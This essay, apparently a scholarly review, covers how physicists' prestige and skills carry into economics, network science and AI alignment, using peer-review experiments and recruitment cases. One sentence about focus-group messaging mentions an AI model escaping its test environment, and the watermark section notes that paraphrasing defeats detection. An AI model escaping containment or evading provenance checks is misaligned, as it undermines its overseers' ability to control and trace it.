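so that it rises with faster and faster oscillations. *Market Crashes as Critical Phenomena?* (2017), a philosophical study, defends the model as a proof of concept for the kind of explanation that econophysicists seek. McCauley, who had every reason to support a fellow physicist, had dismissed it as unfalsifiable because it has too many free parameters. The formula has seven.

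Employers outside universities welcomed physicists much more than economists did. Banks and trading firms had hired physicists since the 1980s. When McCauley spoke to about thirty modelers at the energy company Enron in June 2000, nearly all had trained in physics or engineering, two in mathematics and none in economics. These firms wanted people who could analyze data and write programs, and they did not need economists to approve of the results.

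The physicist Ole Peters has argued, to the public as well as to academics, that economists make a basic mistake when they average over possible outcomes instead of over time. Suppose a gambler's wealth rises by 50% on heads and falls by 40% on tails. The average gain is 5% per toss, but after one head and one tail the gambler has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original wealth, so someone who keeps playing will almost certainly lose nearly everything. Economists have known about gambles like this since the eighteenth century, when Daniel Bernoulli proposed judging them by the logarithm of wealth. Peters published one paper on the subject with Murray Gell-Mann, a Nobel laureate in physics, and another in *Nature Physics*. *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023), an economist's response, accuses him of misunderstanding economics and of using popular and social media to spread his views. It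 does not object to physicists in general, and it welcomes their work on power laws.

### Network research

Sociologists had studied social networks for decades before physicists did. In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram asked people to pass a letter to a stranger through acquaintances, and the letters that arrived had taken only about six steps. In 1998 Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz, two applied mathematicians, published a simple explanation in *Nature*. If 1,000 people stand in a circle and each knows only the ten nearest, two people chosen at random are about 50 steps apart on average. Replacing a few percent of the links with links to random people reduces this average to a handful of steps, while most people's acquaintances still know one another.

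A year later, the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert explained in *Science* why a few web pages have so many links. They assumed that each new page adds m links and is more likely to link to pages that already have many, a process called *preferential attachment*. After t pages have joined, there are about 2mt link ends in total, so a page with k links gains new ones at the rate

m × k/(2mt) = k/(2t).

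A page that joined at time s therefore has about m√(t/s) links by time t. The pages with more than k links are those that joined before t(m/k)², so their share of all pages is (m/k)². Making k ten times as large makes this share a hundred times smaller, which is another power law.

This mechanism was not new. *Disconnected, Fragmented, or United?*, César Hidalgo's review of network science, traces it to John Willis and Udny Yule in 1922 and lists later versions by Herbert Simon in 1955, Robert Merton in 1968 and, on citations, Derek de Solla Price in 1976. Most researchers nevertheless call it the Barabási–Albert model. Gallegati and colleagues also named Simon's 1955 paper as one of two that had anticipated many findings in econophysics. McCauley replied that Simon had not anticipated any of the quantitative results.

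Sociologists noticed that physicists were getting the credit for research on social networks. Phillip Bonacich titled his 2004 review of popular books by Barabási and Watts "The Invasion of the Physicists". In *Isolated social networkers*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, Hargittai (2005) remarked that much of the excitement about social networks concerned research by physicists. Her example was a supposedly new physics paper about voting in the Eurovision Song Contest, but another contributor to the blog had reported similar findings more than a year earlier.

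Linton Freeman, a leading figure in social network analysis, mapped citations among papers on the small-world problem for his 2004 history of the field and found that physicists and social scientists seldom cited one another. This supports the complaint that physicists neglected earlier work, but it also suggests that sociologists were slow to read the physicists. Later, mathematicians and physicists abruptly joined the most cited authors in sociology journals' articles about social networks. Mark Granovetter's 1973 paper on the value of weak ties, such as those between casual acquaintances, was the most cited work both before and after they arrived.

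Freeman also documented influence in the opposite direction. Social network analysts had invented measures of *centrality*, or how important a member is to a network, and physicists and biologists had adopted them. Bonacich and Freeman had each devised some of these measures.

The physicists' defenders replied that rediscovery was only part of the physicists' work. The physicists also connected social networks to networks in cells and in engineering, which sociologists had little reason to study. Watts (2004), in *The “New” Science of Networks*, also reviews their work on how diseases and information spread through different kinds of network. Hidalgo, who trained as a physicist under Barabási, thinks that natural and social scientists want different things. Natural scientists look for features that many networks share, so they are interested in simple mechanisms that reproduce those features.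 Social scientists want to know which of several possible mechanisms produced a particular network.

Physicists' best-known general claim about networks, that power laws appear in many of them, has not held up well. In 2019, Anna Broido and Aaron Clauset tested nearly a thousand networks and found that a log-normal distribution fitted most of them at least as well as a power law. The claim had gained wide attention before anyone tested it so thoroughly. Gallegati and colleagues had warned econophysicists about confusing the two distributions in 2006.

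The Barabási–Albert model was more successful than Price's description of the same process 23 years earlier, and timing and the choice of journal could explain most of the difference. Barabási and Albert published in a journal that scientists in every field read, just as the web was making large networks interesting and easy to measure. The prestige of physics does not easily explain the difference, because Price also had a doctorate in physics, though Barabási and Albert's standing may have helped them get into the journal.

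### Why the outcomes differed

Economists were in the best position to turn physicists away. Van Buskirk and colleagues found that economists agree strongly about which journals matter. A newcomer who publishes elsewhere therefore has few other ways to impress them. Biologists had no single set of gatekeepers, so a physicist whom biochemists ignored could work with geneticists, virologists or crystallographers instead. Social network analysts had their own association and journal, but they did not control what *Nature*, *Science* or trade publishers printed.

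Outside funders helped physicists in both biology and economics, but with different results. Weaver's grants paid scientists to work on biological problems, often alongside biologists, and many of the people these scientists trained later held posts in the life sciences. Trading firms paid physicists to help them make money, and academic economists might never see that work. Outside funding seems to help newcomers gain authority in a field mainly when it brings them into contact with people in that field.

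It also mattered whether insiders wanted the answer. Geneticists wanted to know what genes were made of, and economists wanted to price options. In network research, the physicists took up questions that sociologists recognized, but sociologists already had some of the answers. It is easy to rely too much on hindsight when judging what insiders wanted, however. Historians usually present the *operon*, Jacob and Monod's 1961 model of how bacteria switch groups of genes on and off, as the solution to a fundamental problem that biologists had already defined. García Deister argues that the model's success helped to make the problem look fundamental.

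The simplest explanation for the difference between biology and economics is that the biological results were better confirmed. The structure of DNA suggested how cells copy their genes, and in 1958 Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl tested this by following a heavy form of nitrogen from one generation of bacteria to the next. Few claims about markets can be tested so cleanly. Reputation probably helped physicists in biology find money and recruits in the early years, but it is unlikely to explain the field's lasting success.

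### Survivorship bias

Histories of molecular biology usually begin with the people who succeeded. They can tell us what share of the founders were physicists, but not how likely a physicist was to succeed. To find that out, we also need to know how many physicists tried. Let F be the share of physicists among the founders and E their share among everyone who entered the field. Then

F/E

is the success rate of physicists compared with the average entrant. In Olby's list, three of the eleven founders had trained simply as physicists, so F is about 27%. If physicists were 10% of the entrants, they succeeded 2.7 times as often as average. If they were 40%, they succeeded only about 0.7 times as often. The list is consistent with either conclusion, and it leaves out people like the hospital physicists, who entered medicine and stayed obscure.

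Successful scientists' failures are forgotten too. Olby complains that success stories leave out the work that later scientists rejected. For example, many biochemists once thought that enzymes alone determined the order of the units in a protein. This theory was wrong, but research on it produced useful results. Delbrück's search for new laws of physics receives more attention than most failed projects, probably because he discovered so much else along the way. Smith describes how several of the physicists who had entered biology, and others they had influenced, moved on to the nervous system about two decades later, hoping to explain consciousness. They helped to explain how nerve cells work at the molecular level, but found no new physical principles there either.

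The Rockefeller Foundation's grant records would give a fairer sample, because Weaver chose people before anyone knew how their work would turn out. A historian could follow every physicist he funded, including those whose projects failed, and compare them with the chemists and biologists who received grants in the same years.

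## Does a famous name or a mathematical style change how work is judged?

Even complete grant records could not fully explain why one of Weaver's physicists succeeded. A physicist who moves into biology brings ability, training and perhaps a famous name, and biologists respond to all of them together. Historians can therefore rarely separate the effect of a reputation earned in physics from the effects of selection or of skills brought from physics.

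An experiment can isolate the effect of reputation by giving the same paper to randomly chosen groups of readers under different names.

### The same paper under two names

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, ran such an experiment with a real submission to the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance*. The paper had two authors, both at Chapman University. Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics in 2002, had about 54,000 citations on Google Scholar, while Sabiou Inoua, an early-career research associate, had 42. The editor invited more than 3,300 researchers who had recently published in finance journals to review it, and showed each of them Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither. Nobody had posted the paper online, so reviewers could not look up who wrote it.

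Smith's name made researchers more willing to review the paper. Of those who answered the invitation, 38.5% accepted when it named Smith, compared with 30.7% when it named no author and 28.5% when it named Inoua. The difference between the last two could be due to chance.

The experiment produced 534 reviews. To separate how reviewers judged the paper from whether they agreed to review it, Huber and colleagues concentrated on 313 reviewers whose invitations had named no author, and who saw an author's name only on the manuscript, if at all. If the invitations had named Smith, his admirers might have accepted more often and then written kinder reviews. The table gives these 313 reviewers' recommendations, rounded to whole percentages.

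| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vernon Smith | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Sabiou Inoua | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |

These differences matter because the journal had eventually published 93% of the papers for which it requested revisions after the first round of review. An estimate of a famous name's influence should compare Smith with Inoua, whose rejection rates differed by about 43 percentage points, because unknown researchers normally publish under their own names rather than anonymously.

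That gap may overstate the effect at journals that name the author in the invitation. Reviewers who knew Inoua had written the paper when they agreed to assess it judged it less harshly than those who learned his name later. When the invitation named the author, Inoua's disadvantage compared with anonymous review was no longer statistically significant, but Smith's advantage remained.

It may be reasonable for a reviewer to trust a Nobel laureate more, since laureates presumably write better papers on average. But reviewers also rated Smith's version higher on all six of the publisher's standard questions, including whether the figures and tables were appropriate, which they could see for themselves. Huber and colleagues compare this to the *halo effect*, in which a good first impression raises people's ratings of everything else. Even a reasonable inference from the author's name can cause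 trouble in peer review, because an editor who also knows the name may give credit for it again after the reviewers already have.

The experiment used one laureate and one manuscript, and reviewers disagreed about the manuscript even when they saw no author's name. Reputation might matter less for a paper with an obvious error or breakthrough. The two names may also suggest different national origins, so some of the harsher treatment of Inoua could reflect prejudice about origin. Reviewers may have been more careful than usual because they knew they were in a study of peer review, although they did not know what it was testing.

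### The Matthew effect

The sociologist Robert Merton had described this pattern in 1968. He argued that eminent scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little, and called this the *Matthew effect*, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about those who have much receiving more. He also pointed out that the French Academy has only 40 seats, so it has always excluded some people as talented as its members. An honor can create a large difference in standing between people of similar ability.

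Azoulay, Stuart and Wang used such an honor to measure the effect in *Matthew: Effect or Fable?*, a 2012 working paper published in a journal in 2014. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American research funder, periodically appoints leading life scientists as investigators and gives them generous budgets. The money could improve their later work, so the economists counted new citations to papers that the scientists had published before they were appointed. The content of those papers was already fixed, so an appointment could change only how much attention they got.

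They paired 3,636 of these papers with papers by winners of early-career prizes. Both papers in a pair had appeared in the same journal and year, had about the same number of authors, and had attracted citations at a similar rate until the appointment. Afterwards, the new investigators' papers gained only a small, brief advantage overall. Papers published at least three years before the appointment showed no clear gain as a group, but those from the year just before it gained about 24 more citations over the next decade than their counterparts, which averaged 68. That would move a typical paper from the 72nd to the 81st percentile.

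Even this result may overstate the effect of reputation. A paper published the year before has had little time to collect citations, so matching on past citations is least informative for the papers that gained most. If the selection committee was good at spotting important new work, some of those papers would have been cited more than their matches anyway. The economists found that the extra citations did not come from elite scientists, the group from which the institute recruits its judges. This makes favoritism by the judges less likely, but they may still have correctly identified important new papers.

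Among these recent papers, the advantage was about twice as large in less prestigious journals. It was also larger for papers on newer topics, papers that drew on several areas of research, and papers by scientists who were less eminent before the appointment. Azoulay told MIT News that the effect was much stronger where people had more reason to doubt the quality of the work or the scientist.

A standard way of combining evidence explains why uncertainty matters. Suppose a reader's own examination suggests that a paper has quality x, while the author's record leads the reader to expect quality μ. A reader who uses both will estimate the quality as

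λx + (1 − λ)μ,

where λ is between 0 and 1, and is higher for readers who can judge the paper well. If the same paper appears under two names that create expectations μ₁ and μ₂, the estimates differ by

(1 − λ)(μ₁ − μ₂).

If readers expect 80 from a famous author and 40 from an unknown one, an expert with λ = 0.9 will rate the same work 4 points higher under the famous name, while a reader with λ = 0.5 will rate it 20 points higher. Both may be reasoning sensibly, but the famous author still gains influence that the work alone would not have earned.

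A name can also affect whether people read the work. Azoulay and his coauthors describe Simcoe and Waguespack's study of proposals for internet standards, in which "et al." sometimes hid authors' names more or less at random. People were less likely to download a proposal when "et al." hid a high-status author than when it hid a low-status one.

### Nonsense mathematics

A discipline's reputation may also carry over through its style, even when readers don't know who the author is. Kimmo Eriksson, a Swedish mathematician who had moved into social science, thought researchers there sometimes used equations mainly to make a paper look impressive. To test whether this works, Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, paid 200 Americans 50 cents each to rate the abstracts of two published papers from 0 to 100, one about food sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait and the other about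 former prisoners looking for work. The participants all reported having a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research.

He added a sentence to one of the two abstracts, chosen at random. The sentence introduced a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and included an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned such effects, so the equation would have been meaningless in either.

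On average, participants rated the abstract with the equation 4.7 points higher than the one without. The advantage was 6.6 points among people with degrees in the humanities or social sciences, and 13.9 among those with degrees in education and other fields. People with degrees in mathematics, science or technology rated it 1.3 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 16 participants had medical degrees, too few to tell whether the equation impressed them. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

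However, the added sentence also made the study seem to include a model as well as data, and readers may have given credit for that extra work, whatever they thought of the equation. Eriksson could have tested this by adding an equally irrelevant sentence without mathematics to some abstracts. Most participants had only a master's degree, so specialist reviewers might respond differently. And if mathematical training helps people recognize nonsense, it is a little surprising that the scientists and mathematicians did not mark the abstract down more.

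Eriksson compares his result to a 2008 experiment by Weisberg and colleagues, who added irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of psychological phenomena. Non-experts found the explanations more satisfying with the neuroscience, but neuroscience experts did not. Both results suggest that technical material impresses people most when they can't assess it. Even a little-known mathematician might benefit from this unintentionally in a less mathematical field.

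### Judgment across fields

These experiments mostly don't test whether a researcher's prestige carries over to another field. Smith is an economist, and researchers in finance, a closely related field, judged his paper. The Howard Hughes investigators were life scientists, and most citations to their papers came from other life scientists. Eriksson's readers came from different fields, but he varied the mathematical style rather than the author.

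The size of the effect within a field is a poor guide to its size across fields, because changing fields has two opposing effects in the formula above. Biologists who can't follow a physicist's methods have a low λ, so they should rely more on the physicist's reputation. But success in physics is weaker evidence of good work in biology than success in biology is, so it should raise their expectations, μ, by less. A famous physicist could therefore gain either more or less among biologists than a famous biologist would.

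Azoulay, Stuart and Wang offer a little evidence on this. After an appointment, citations to a paper rose by about 10% from outside its field and about 20% from within it. But they defined a field as a small set of closely related papers, so many of the outside citations probably came from biologists working on a neighboring problem.

*Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?*, a study of 21,535 articles at 71 leading computer science conferences, found that people who had not published at a conference before had a smaller share of its papers if reviewers could see authors' names. Familiar names may have helped established authors. But conferences choose their own review systems, and the ones that hide names may attract more newcomers for other reasons.

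A test of conversion could adapt the design of Huber and colleagues. Reviewers in one field would assess the same paper under the name of a famous insider, an equally famous outsider or an unknown author. Let A be the share of reviewers who do not recommend rejection. Panofsky's exchange rate between the two fields would then be

e = (A(outsider) − A(unknown)) / (A(insider) − A(unknown)).

In the finance experiment, A was 77% for Smith and 35% for Inoua. If A had been 56% under a famous physicist's name, e would be (56 − 35)/(77 − 35), or 0.5. Adding an unknown physicist would show how much of the famous physicist's advantage came from the reputation of physics and how much from personal reputation.

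### Do eminent endorsers change beliefs about AI risk?

Most people following the public debate about AI can't check technical claims at all, so the formula suggests that famous names from other fields should have a large effect there. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested messages about AI risk, but they provide little evidence on whether it matters who delivers them.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts and randomly assigned them readings on AI safety, including one by the prominent computer scientist Stuart Russell. The readings differed in content as well as authorship, so if Russell's readers changed their minds more, the reason could be his argument rather than his fame.

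The same problem affects *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of 89 people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of the people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. This fits the idea that people who know less rely more on what others tell them, but more of the arguments were also new to them. The audience had chosen to come, and the survey had no comparison group.

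In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found little strong evidence that warnings from authority figures had increased public interest in regulating AI. They argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilize people for long, and that concrete harms are a better starting point. In *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), Engagious reported similar results from focus groups held that summer. An effective message began with jobs, privacy and harm to children, then described an AI model that had escaped its test environment, and only then turned to catastrophe. Describing such an incident worked better than referring to technology leaders. But the focus groups were small and did not randomly assign people to different messages.

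*Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment outside AI policy that better isolated the effect of a message's source. Researchers showed more than 1,500 Americans messages on subjects such as paying college athletes. The messages changed people's views by almost 10 percentage points, but it made no difference whether a label attributed them to AI or to a human expert, even though most participants believed the labels. The expert was anonymous, however, and a Nobel laureate's name might have a different effect. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about scientific consensus increased support for beneficial uses of AI, but agreement among many scientists may work differently from the fame of one.

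Experiments like these can miss one of the main benefits of a famous name, because every participant sees the message. Outside the laboratory, journalists and officials first decide whom to listen to. A laureate's signature could bring a warning to millions of people who would not otherwise see it, even if it makes none of them more likely to believe it.

### Epistemic trespassing

Whether audiences should listen to experts from other fields is a separate question. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Ballantyne (2018) uses the title phrase to describe experts passing judgment on questions outside their competence. His main example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could prevent colds and treat serious diseases. Medical researchers ran studies and did not find these benefits. Pauling accused them of fraud and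 careless science, while vitamin manufacturers financed his campaign.

Ballantyne defines a field by its questions, and an expert as someone with enough of the relevant evidence to answer them responsibly and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Trespassers lack the evidence, the skill, or both. He thinks they may investigate another field's questions but shouldn't hold confident opinions about the answers.

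Trespassing is common because many questions are *hybridized*, meaning that answering them requires evidence or skills from several fields. Explaining the extinction of the dinosaurs, for example, requires paleontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Ballantyne argues that experts who realize they are missing something relevant should become less confident unless they have a good defense. They might show that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, as an astronomer could say of astrology, or that their own evidence already settles the matter. He thinks these defenses rarely work, because researchers often dismiss fields they know little about, and a question that one field had settled would seldom remain in dispute.

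Ballantyne cites evidence from psychology that skills often don't transfer, especially between dissimilar tasks, in response to the most tempting defense, which is that they do. In a 1941 experiment, boys who had learned how water bends light adapted faster than others when a submerged target moved to a different depth. But people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve one about warfare with the same underlying structure. People also apply skills where they don't belong. When researchers told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three-quarters gave a number.

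Ballantyne concludes that experts who enter a new field should not count on their skills transferring until they have a record of good judgment there. This is reasonable, but evidence from schoolchildren and puzzle solvers is a weak guide to professional scientists, who may spend years learning a new subject. Delbrück had little record in bacteriology when he began to work on phages, yet his mathematics transferred. Since most important questions probably require some work outside one's own field, Ballantyne suggests that researchers should never do it alone, and should test their answers on colleagues from the other field. Delbrück did something close to this by working with Luria.

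Ballantyne's critics think he still gives established fields too much authority. In a blog post, *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economics writer Noah Smith objects that he relies on anecdotes and conjecture, and asks who gets to draw the boundaries of expertise. Bourdieu would have recognized the problem, since people with authority in a field benefit from keeping others out. If a question belongs to several fields, the insiders are trespassing too. An economist who rejects a physicist's model of a market crash may know more about markets but less about critical phenomena, so Ballantyne's argument should make both less confident.

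Other critics emphasize what outsiders contribute. *Friend or Foe?* (2024) argues that some major discoveries depended on trespassers who changed how a field approached a problem. *Qualifying the praise of outsiders* (2024), a post by a philosopher of science who also works on music, quotes William Lycan's stronger claim that an outsider is more likely than an insider to make an interesting contribution to a small philosophical literature. Lycan may be right about such literatures, because a newcomer can read most of the important work in a few months. But famous discoveries by outsiders can't show how often outsiders are right. Hill and colleagues found that researchers' papers usually do worse when they move far from their earlier work.

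Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, take a position between Ballantyne and his critics. They think outsiders have the relevant skills more often than most philosophers have recognized, but must also know whose opinions to take seriously and how the debate has developed. This is hard to learn from outside the field. A physicist reading about inequality might be able to check every equation in an economics paper without knowing that most economists had stopped believing its main assumption.

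## What have physicists and mathematicians gained by moving into alignment?

People who try to bring physicists and mathematicians into AI alignment usually want their technical ability or their credibility, and have often hoped for both from the same person. Technical ability is useful only if the recruits go on to do good research. Because credibility is useful as soon as people hear who has joined, someone recruited for it can gain a post, money and attention before producing anything in the new field.

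### Kaplan's proposals

In May 2016 Jared Kaplan, then an assistant professor of physics at Johns Hopkins University, talked to the charitable funder Open Philanthropy about how to interest physicists in research on the risks of advanced AI. According to its notes, *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, May 24, 2016* (2016), he expected undergraduates and new graduate students to be the most willing to change careers, although it is hard to tell so early who is talented. He thought senior physicists might come to a conference but would probably not change fields.

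Kaplan also thought the funder could hold one conference to persuade some of the senior physicists that the research mattered, then a second for junior physicists, where the senior physicists who had been persuaded would speak and "lend credibility to the issue." This differs from the conversion of prestige that the status-gradient thesis describes, because the senior physicists would have influenced other physicists, who already respected them. They would not have needed standing among alignment researchers, but they would still have been vouching for a subject in which they had done no work.

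Kaplan thought a research agenda, some papers and a few credible supporters would probably not convince physicists, who had often seen people promote a subfield on the strength of research that turned out to be wrong. Most did not consider AI risk important, and few knew enough about it to assess the technical arguments. They might also wonder why anyone was recruiting physicists instead of computer scientists. Being unable to assess the arguments gave them more reason to rely on recommendations, but by his account they had learned to discount those too.

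His other suggestions relied on money and practical help, such as fellowships, job interviews and a summer program for undergraduates. He thought most scientists use grants to continue what they were already doing, but that tens or hundreds of millions of dollars could change what they worked on. As a smaller effort, he cited an offer from Jim Simons, the mathematician who founded the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies. Simons was offering $2.5 million a year, for four to seven years, to groups of professors who wanted to create or revive a subfield.

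Kaplan later made the move himself. In 2020 he and researchers at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, showed that a language model's prediction error falls in a regular way as the model grows. If N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, and neither data nor computing power is in short supply, the error is roughly

L(N) = (N₀/N)^0.076,

where N₀ is a constant. A model with ten times as many parameters therefore has about 16% less error, since 10^(−0.076) is about 0.84. In 2021 Kaplan co-founded Anthropic, where he became chief science officer.

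That post gave him far more power over alignment research than a speaker at a conference for physicists would have had. But he got it after an important result in machine learning, and his standing as a physicist explains little of why he got it. His training may have helped with the result, because physicists often look for power laws like this one. He may also have been an unusually able researcher who would have done well in machine learning without a physics degree.

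### Paying for a Fields medallist

Other recruiters wanted to begin with the most eminent researchers. In online discussions of alignment, their usual example was Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, who won the Fields Medal in 2006. Colbourn (2023), in *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*, proposed paying him, or perhaps any Fields medallist, about $5 million to work on alignment for a year. Colbourn also suggested that a panel of leading alignment researchers could name the people they most wanted from any field. Contracts might be as short as three months, and Colbourn was willing to consider sums of up to $1 billion. The fellowship could also pay employers who objected.

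Colbourn's proposal had both aims. He expected people with great achievements in one field to be more likely than others to succeed in another, though he acknowledged Michael Jordan, who did not become a top baseball player, as a counterexample. He also thought the offer would need the backing of a prestigious university and well-known academics to be taken seriously. He described a chicken-and-egg problem in which alignment needed prestige to attract the people who would give it prestige.

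Eliezer Yudkowsky, who began writing about the dangers of advanced AI long before most researchers took an interest, raised two objections. He said his organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would gladly pay Tao if he wanted to work on the problem. But every adviser he had consulted thought that nobody could pay people of that caliber to work on something that did not interest them, and he believed experience with university professors had confirmed this.

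There are counterexamples, but they help the plan less than they seem to. Abhinav Kumar, a co-author of a celebrated paper on packing spheres in 24 dimensions, left a post at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for Renaissance Technologies. The Chinese technology company Huawei recruited four Fields medallists, but as Colbourn notes, they continued to work on subjects close to their earlier research, so Huawei did not have to change their interests.

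Yudkowsky's second objection was that money would attract the wrong people. In mathematics, researchers find out fairly quickly whether a proof works, so other mathematicians can identify who is exceptionally good. Feedback in alignment is much slower and less reliable. A mathematician might do worse work without quick correction, might not recognize the hard parts of the problem, and might not be able to tell good work from bad. Yudkowsky added that the funders couldn't tell either, unless he personally evaluated everything for them.

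This is a serious argument about skill, and it also supports the suspicion that reputation would have outsized influence. If neither the medallist nor the funder can tell whether the research is any good, the funder has to rely on the medal. But the argument depends on Yudkowsky's own judgment of what good research is, so anyone who doubts his view of alignment has less reason to accept it. Bourdieu would have expected an established member of a field to claim the right to define what counts as good work in it. Colbourn replied that the disagreement was a reason to try the experiment.

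In June 2022, a user of the discussion site LessWrong who signed as P. drafted an email asking Tao to work on alignment. The draft relied heavily on two endorsements, quoting Yudkowsky's remark about paying Tao and mentioning that Demis Hassabis, head of the AI company DeepMind, had spoken of wanting Tao on a team once powerful AI was near. P. told other users that Tao might trust Hassabis's judgment because Hassabis was an AI researcher.

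Other users thought the email would fail. One pointed out that people with high status in P.'s eyes might not have high status in Tao's, and that the draft seemed to pass on orders from them. Another, who had a background in mathematics, warned that Tao received many messages from cranks, and suggested that an academic who took AI risk seriously should approach him instead. These users worried that prestige in alignment would not carry over to mathematics, because a mathematician had little reason to share the recognition that leading figures in alignment gave one another. P. dropped the plan after hearing that someone with better prospects would contact Tao.

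Supporters of such plans also hoped that each eminent recruit would attract others. When Scott Aaronson, a well-known computer scientist, announced that he would work on alignment, one commenter predicted a "virtuous cycle" in which high-status academics would persuade one another. Another thought such people might matter more as ambassadors than as researchers. But this commenter also warned that eminent outsiders might not impress leading machine learning researchers and that the strategy could backfire.

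A simple model shows how strong this effect would have to be. Suppose that each eminent recruit persuades q others on average, and that each of those does the same. If q is less than 1, one recruit eventually leads to a total of

1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q)

recruits, including the first. With q = 0.2, recruiting one person brings in 1.25 people altogether, and with q = 0.5 it brings in two. The process can sustain itself only if q is at least 1. Nobody has measured q, but no succession of famous mathematicians followed Aaronson into alignment, so it was probably well below 1.

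Nobody carried out Colbourn's plan. He privately contacted many people and organizations, but none would take it on. He was about to publish it in November 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, ending a major source of funding for AI safety, and it seemed the wrong time to propose spending so much money. By the time he published it in March 2023, he thought a worldwide halt to the development of highly capable AI was more urgent. Tao did not move into alignment. When he spoke about AI at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, he discussed its effects on mathematics.

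### Scott Aaronson at OpenAI

Aaronson, of the University of Texas at Austin, was known for research on what quantum computers can and can't do, and for a widely read blog. He had known about alignment for years without working on it. Early in 2022 he wrote that it would take an irresistible technical problem to draw him in. Colbourn recounts that readers of his blog then asked him what it would take, and Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, made him an offer. A commenter on P.'s post reported that Aaronson's provisional terms were a year's leave from his job and $500,000. He joined OpenAI that June and stayed for two years.

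His reputation clearly helped bring about the offer, because an unknown complexity theorist would not have had thousands of readers who could ask the question. But part of that reputation was for explaining ideas to the public, which is separate from the prestige of his discipline.

Aaronson's main project was a watermark for text, which would let OpenAI recognize what its models had written. A language model writes by giving each possible next word i a probability p(i) and picking one at random. (Strictly, it picks fragments of words.) Aaronson proposed using a secret function of the preceding words to give each candidate a number r(i) between 0 and 1. These numbers look random to anyone without the key. The model then picks the word with the largest value of

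r(i)^(1/p(i)).

This doesn't change the quality of the text. If r(i) is random, −ln r(i)/p(i) behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at rate p(i). The word with the largest value of the expression above is the one whose event happens first. Word i's event happens first with probability p(i), so the word is chosen with the same probability as before.

Someone with the key can still see that the chosen words have unusually high values of r. If every choice were between two equally likely words, the average value would be 2/3, compared with 1/2 in text written by a person. Over a thousand words, chance would almost never produce such a difference. The method fails where the model has no real choice, such as when it copies a famous quotation.

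Aaronson's watermark for AI-generated text is a clear case of transferred skill. Theoretical computer scientists have long studied numbers that look random but are not, and he used the idea to make a language model's output detectable. In a November 2022 talk in Austin, he acknowledged that a user could remove the watermark by having another model paraphrase the text. OpenAI built a prototype but had not released it for ChatGPT when he left in 2024.

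A French organizer of AI safety courses concluded that Aaronson's watermarking work had not really helped AI safety, because he had applied familiar techniques to a convenient problem. The objection to familiar techniques is weak, since recruiters hope newcomers will apply them to new problems, as Delbrück did with bacteria. The objection to the choice of problem is stronger, because a watermark can help catch cheating students and propagandists but does nothing to make an AI system pursue what people intend. Aaronson gained a well-placed job and an audience for his opinions on AI before he had any results in alignment, but little control over what other alignment researchers did.

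One disappointing case is weak evidence about the wider strategy of recruiting eminent researchers. If each recruit had a 10% chance of making an important contribution, most would fail. Recruiters would need 22 of them for a 90% chance of at least one success, because 0.9²² is about 0.1.

### Would physicists do better?

The strongest case for recruiting physicists rests on their skill rather than their fame. Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, argued that most alignment researchers choose problems because they are easy, like a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. He imagined two newcomers to the field. Alice spends months on the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows, realizes that she is making no progress, and leaves to work on policy. Bob studies how AI systems might debate one another, produces some small results and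 gets more funding, so he stays in the field even if his results don't matter.

Wentworth also thought that newcomers avoid the hardest questions because they can't see how to begin. In his experience, physicists who understand these questions tend to see immediately how to start. He therefore wanted to recruit people with roughly the ability and knowledge of a "physics postdoc," and he thought that doctorates in most other technical fields, including machine learning, did not require comparable general skill. He did not insist on the qualification itself, since he had only an undergraduate degree. He blamed the field's weakness partly on recruitment through student clubs associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. He said these clubs attracted fairly ordinary science students.

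The French organizer replied that attempts to select for brilliance had already failed. About two years earlier, the organizer had sought out medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad and students at the École normale supérieure in Paris, one of France's most selective institutions, and arranged a symposium for such people on building AI systems that accept correction. Few of the best students went on to succeed in the field. Those who did were more often motivated from the start, familiar with the community's writings, good at weighing evidence, and willing to publish their work online. The organizer therefore stopped selecting course participants mainly for intelligence.

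These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Wentworth argued that years of technical study were essential and that his attempts to train people quickly had not replaced them. Olympiad medallists and students have the talent but not the years of study, so their failure hardly tests his claim. Another member of the French network made a similar point and added that they had not tried to recruit doctoral students.

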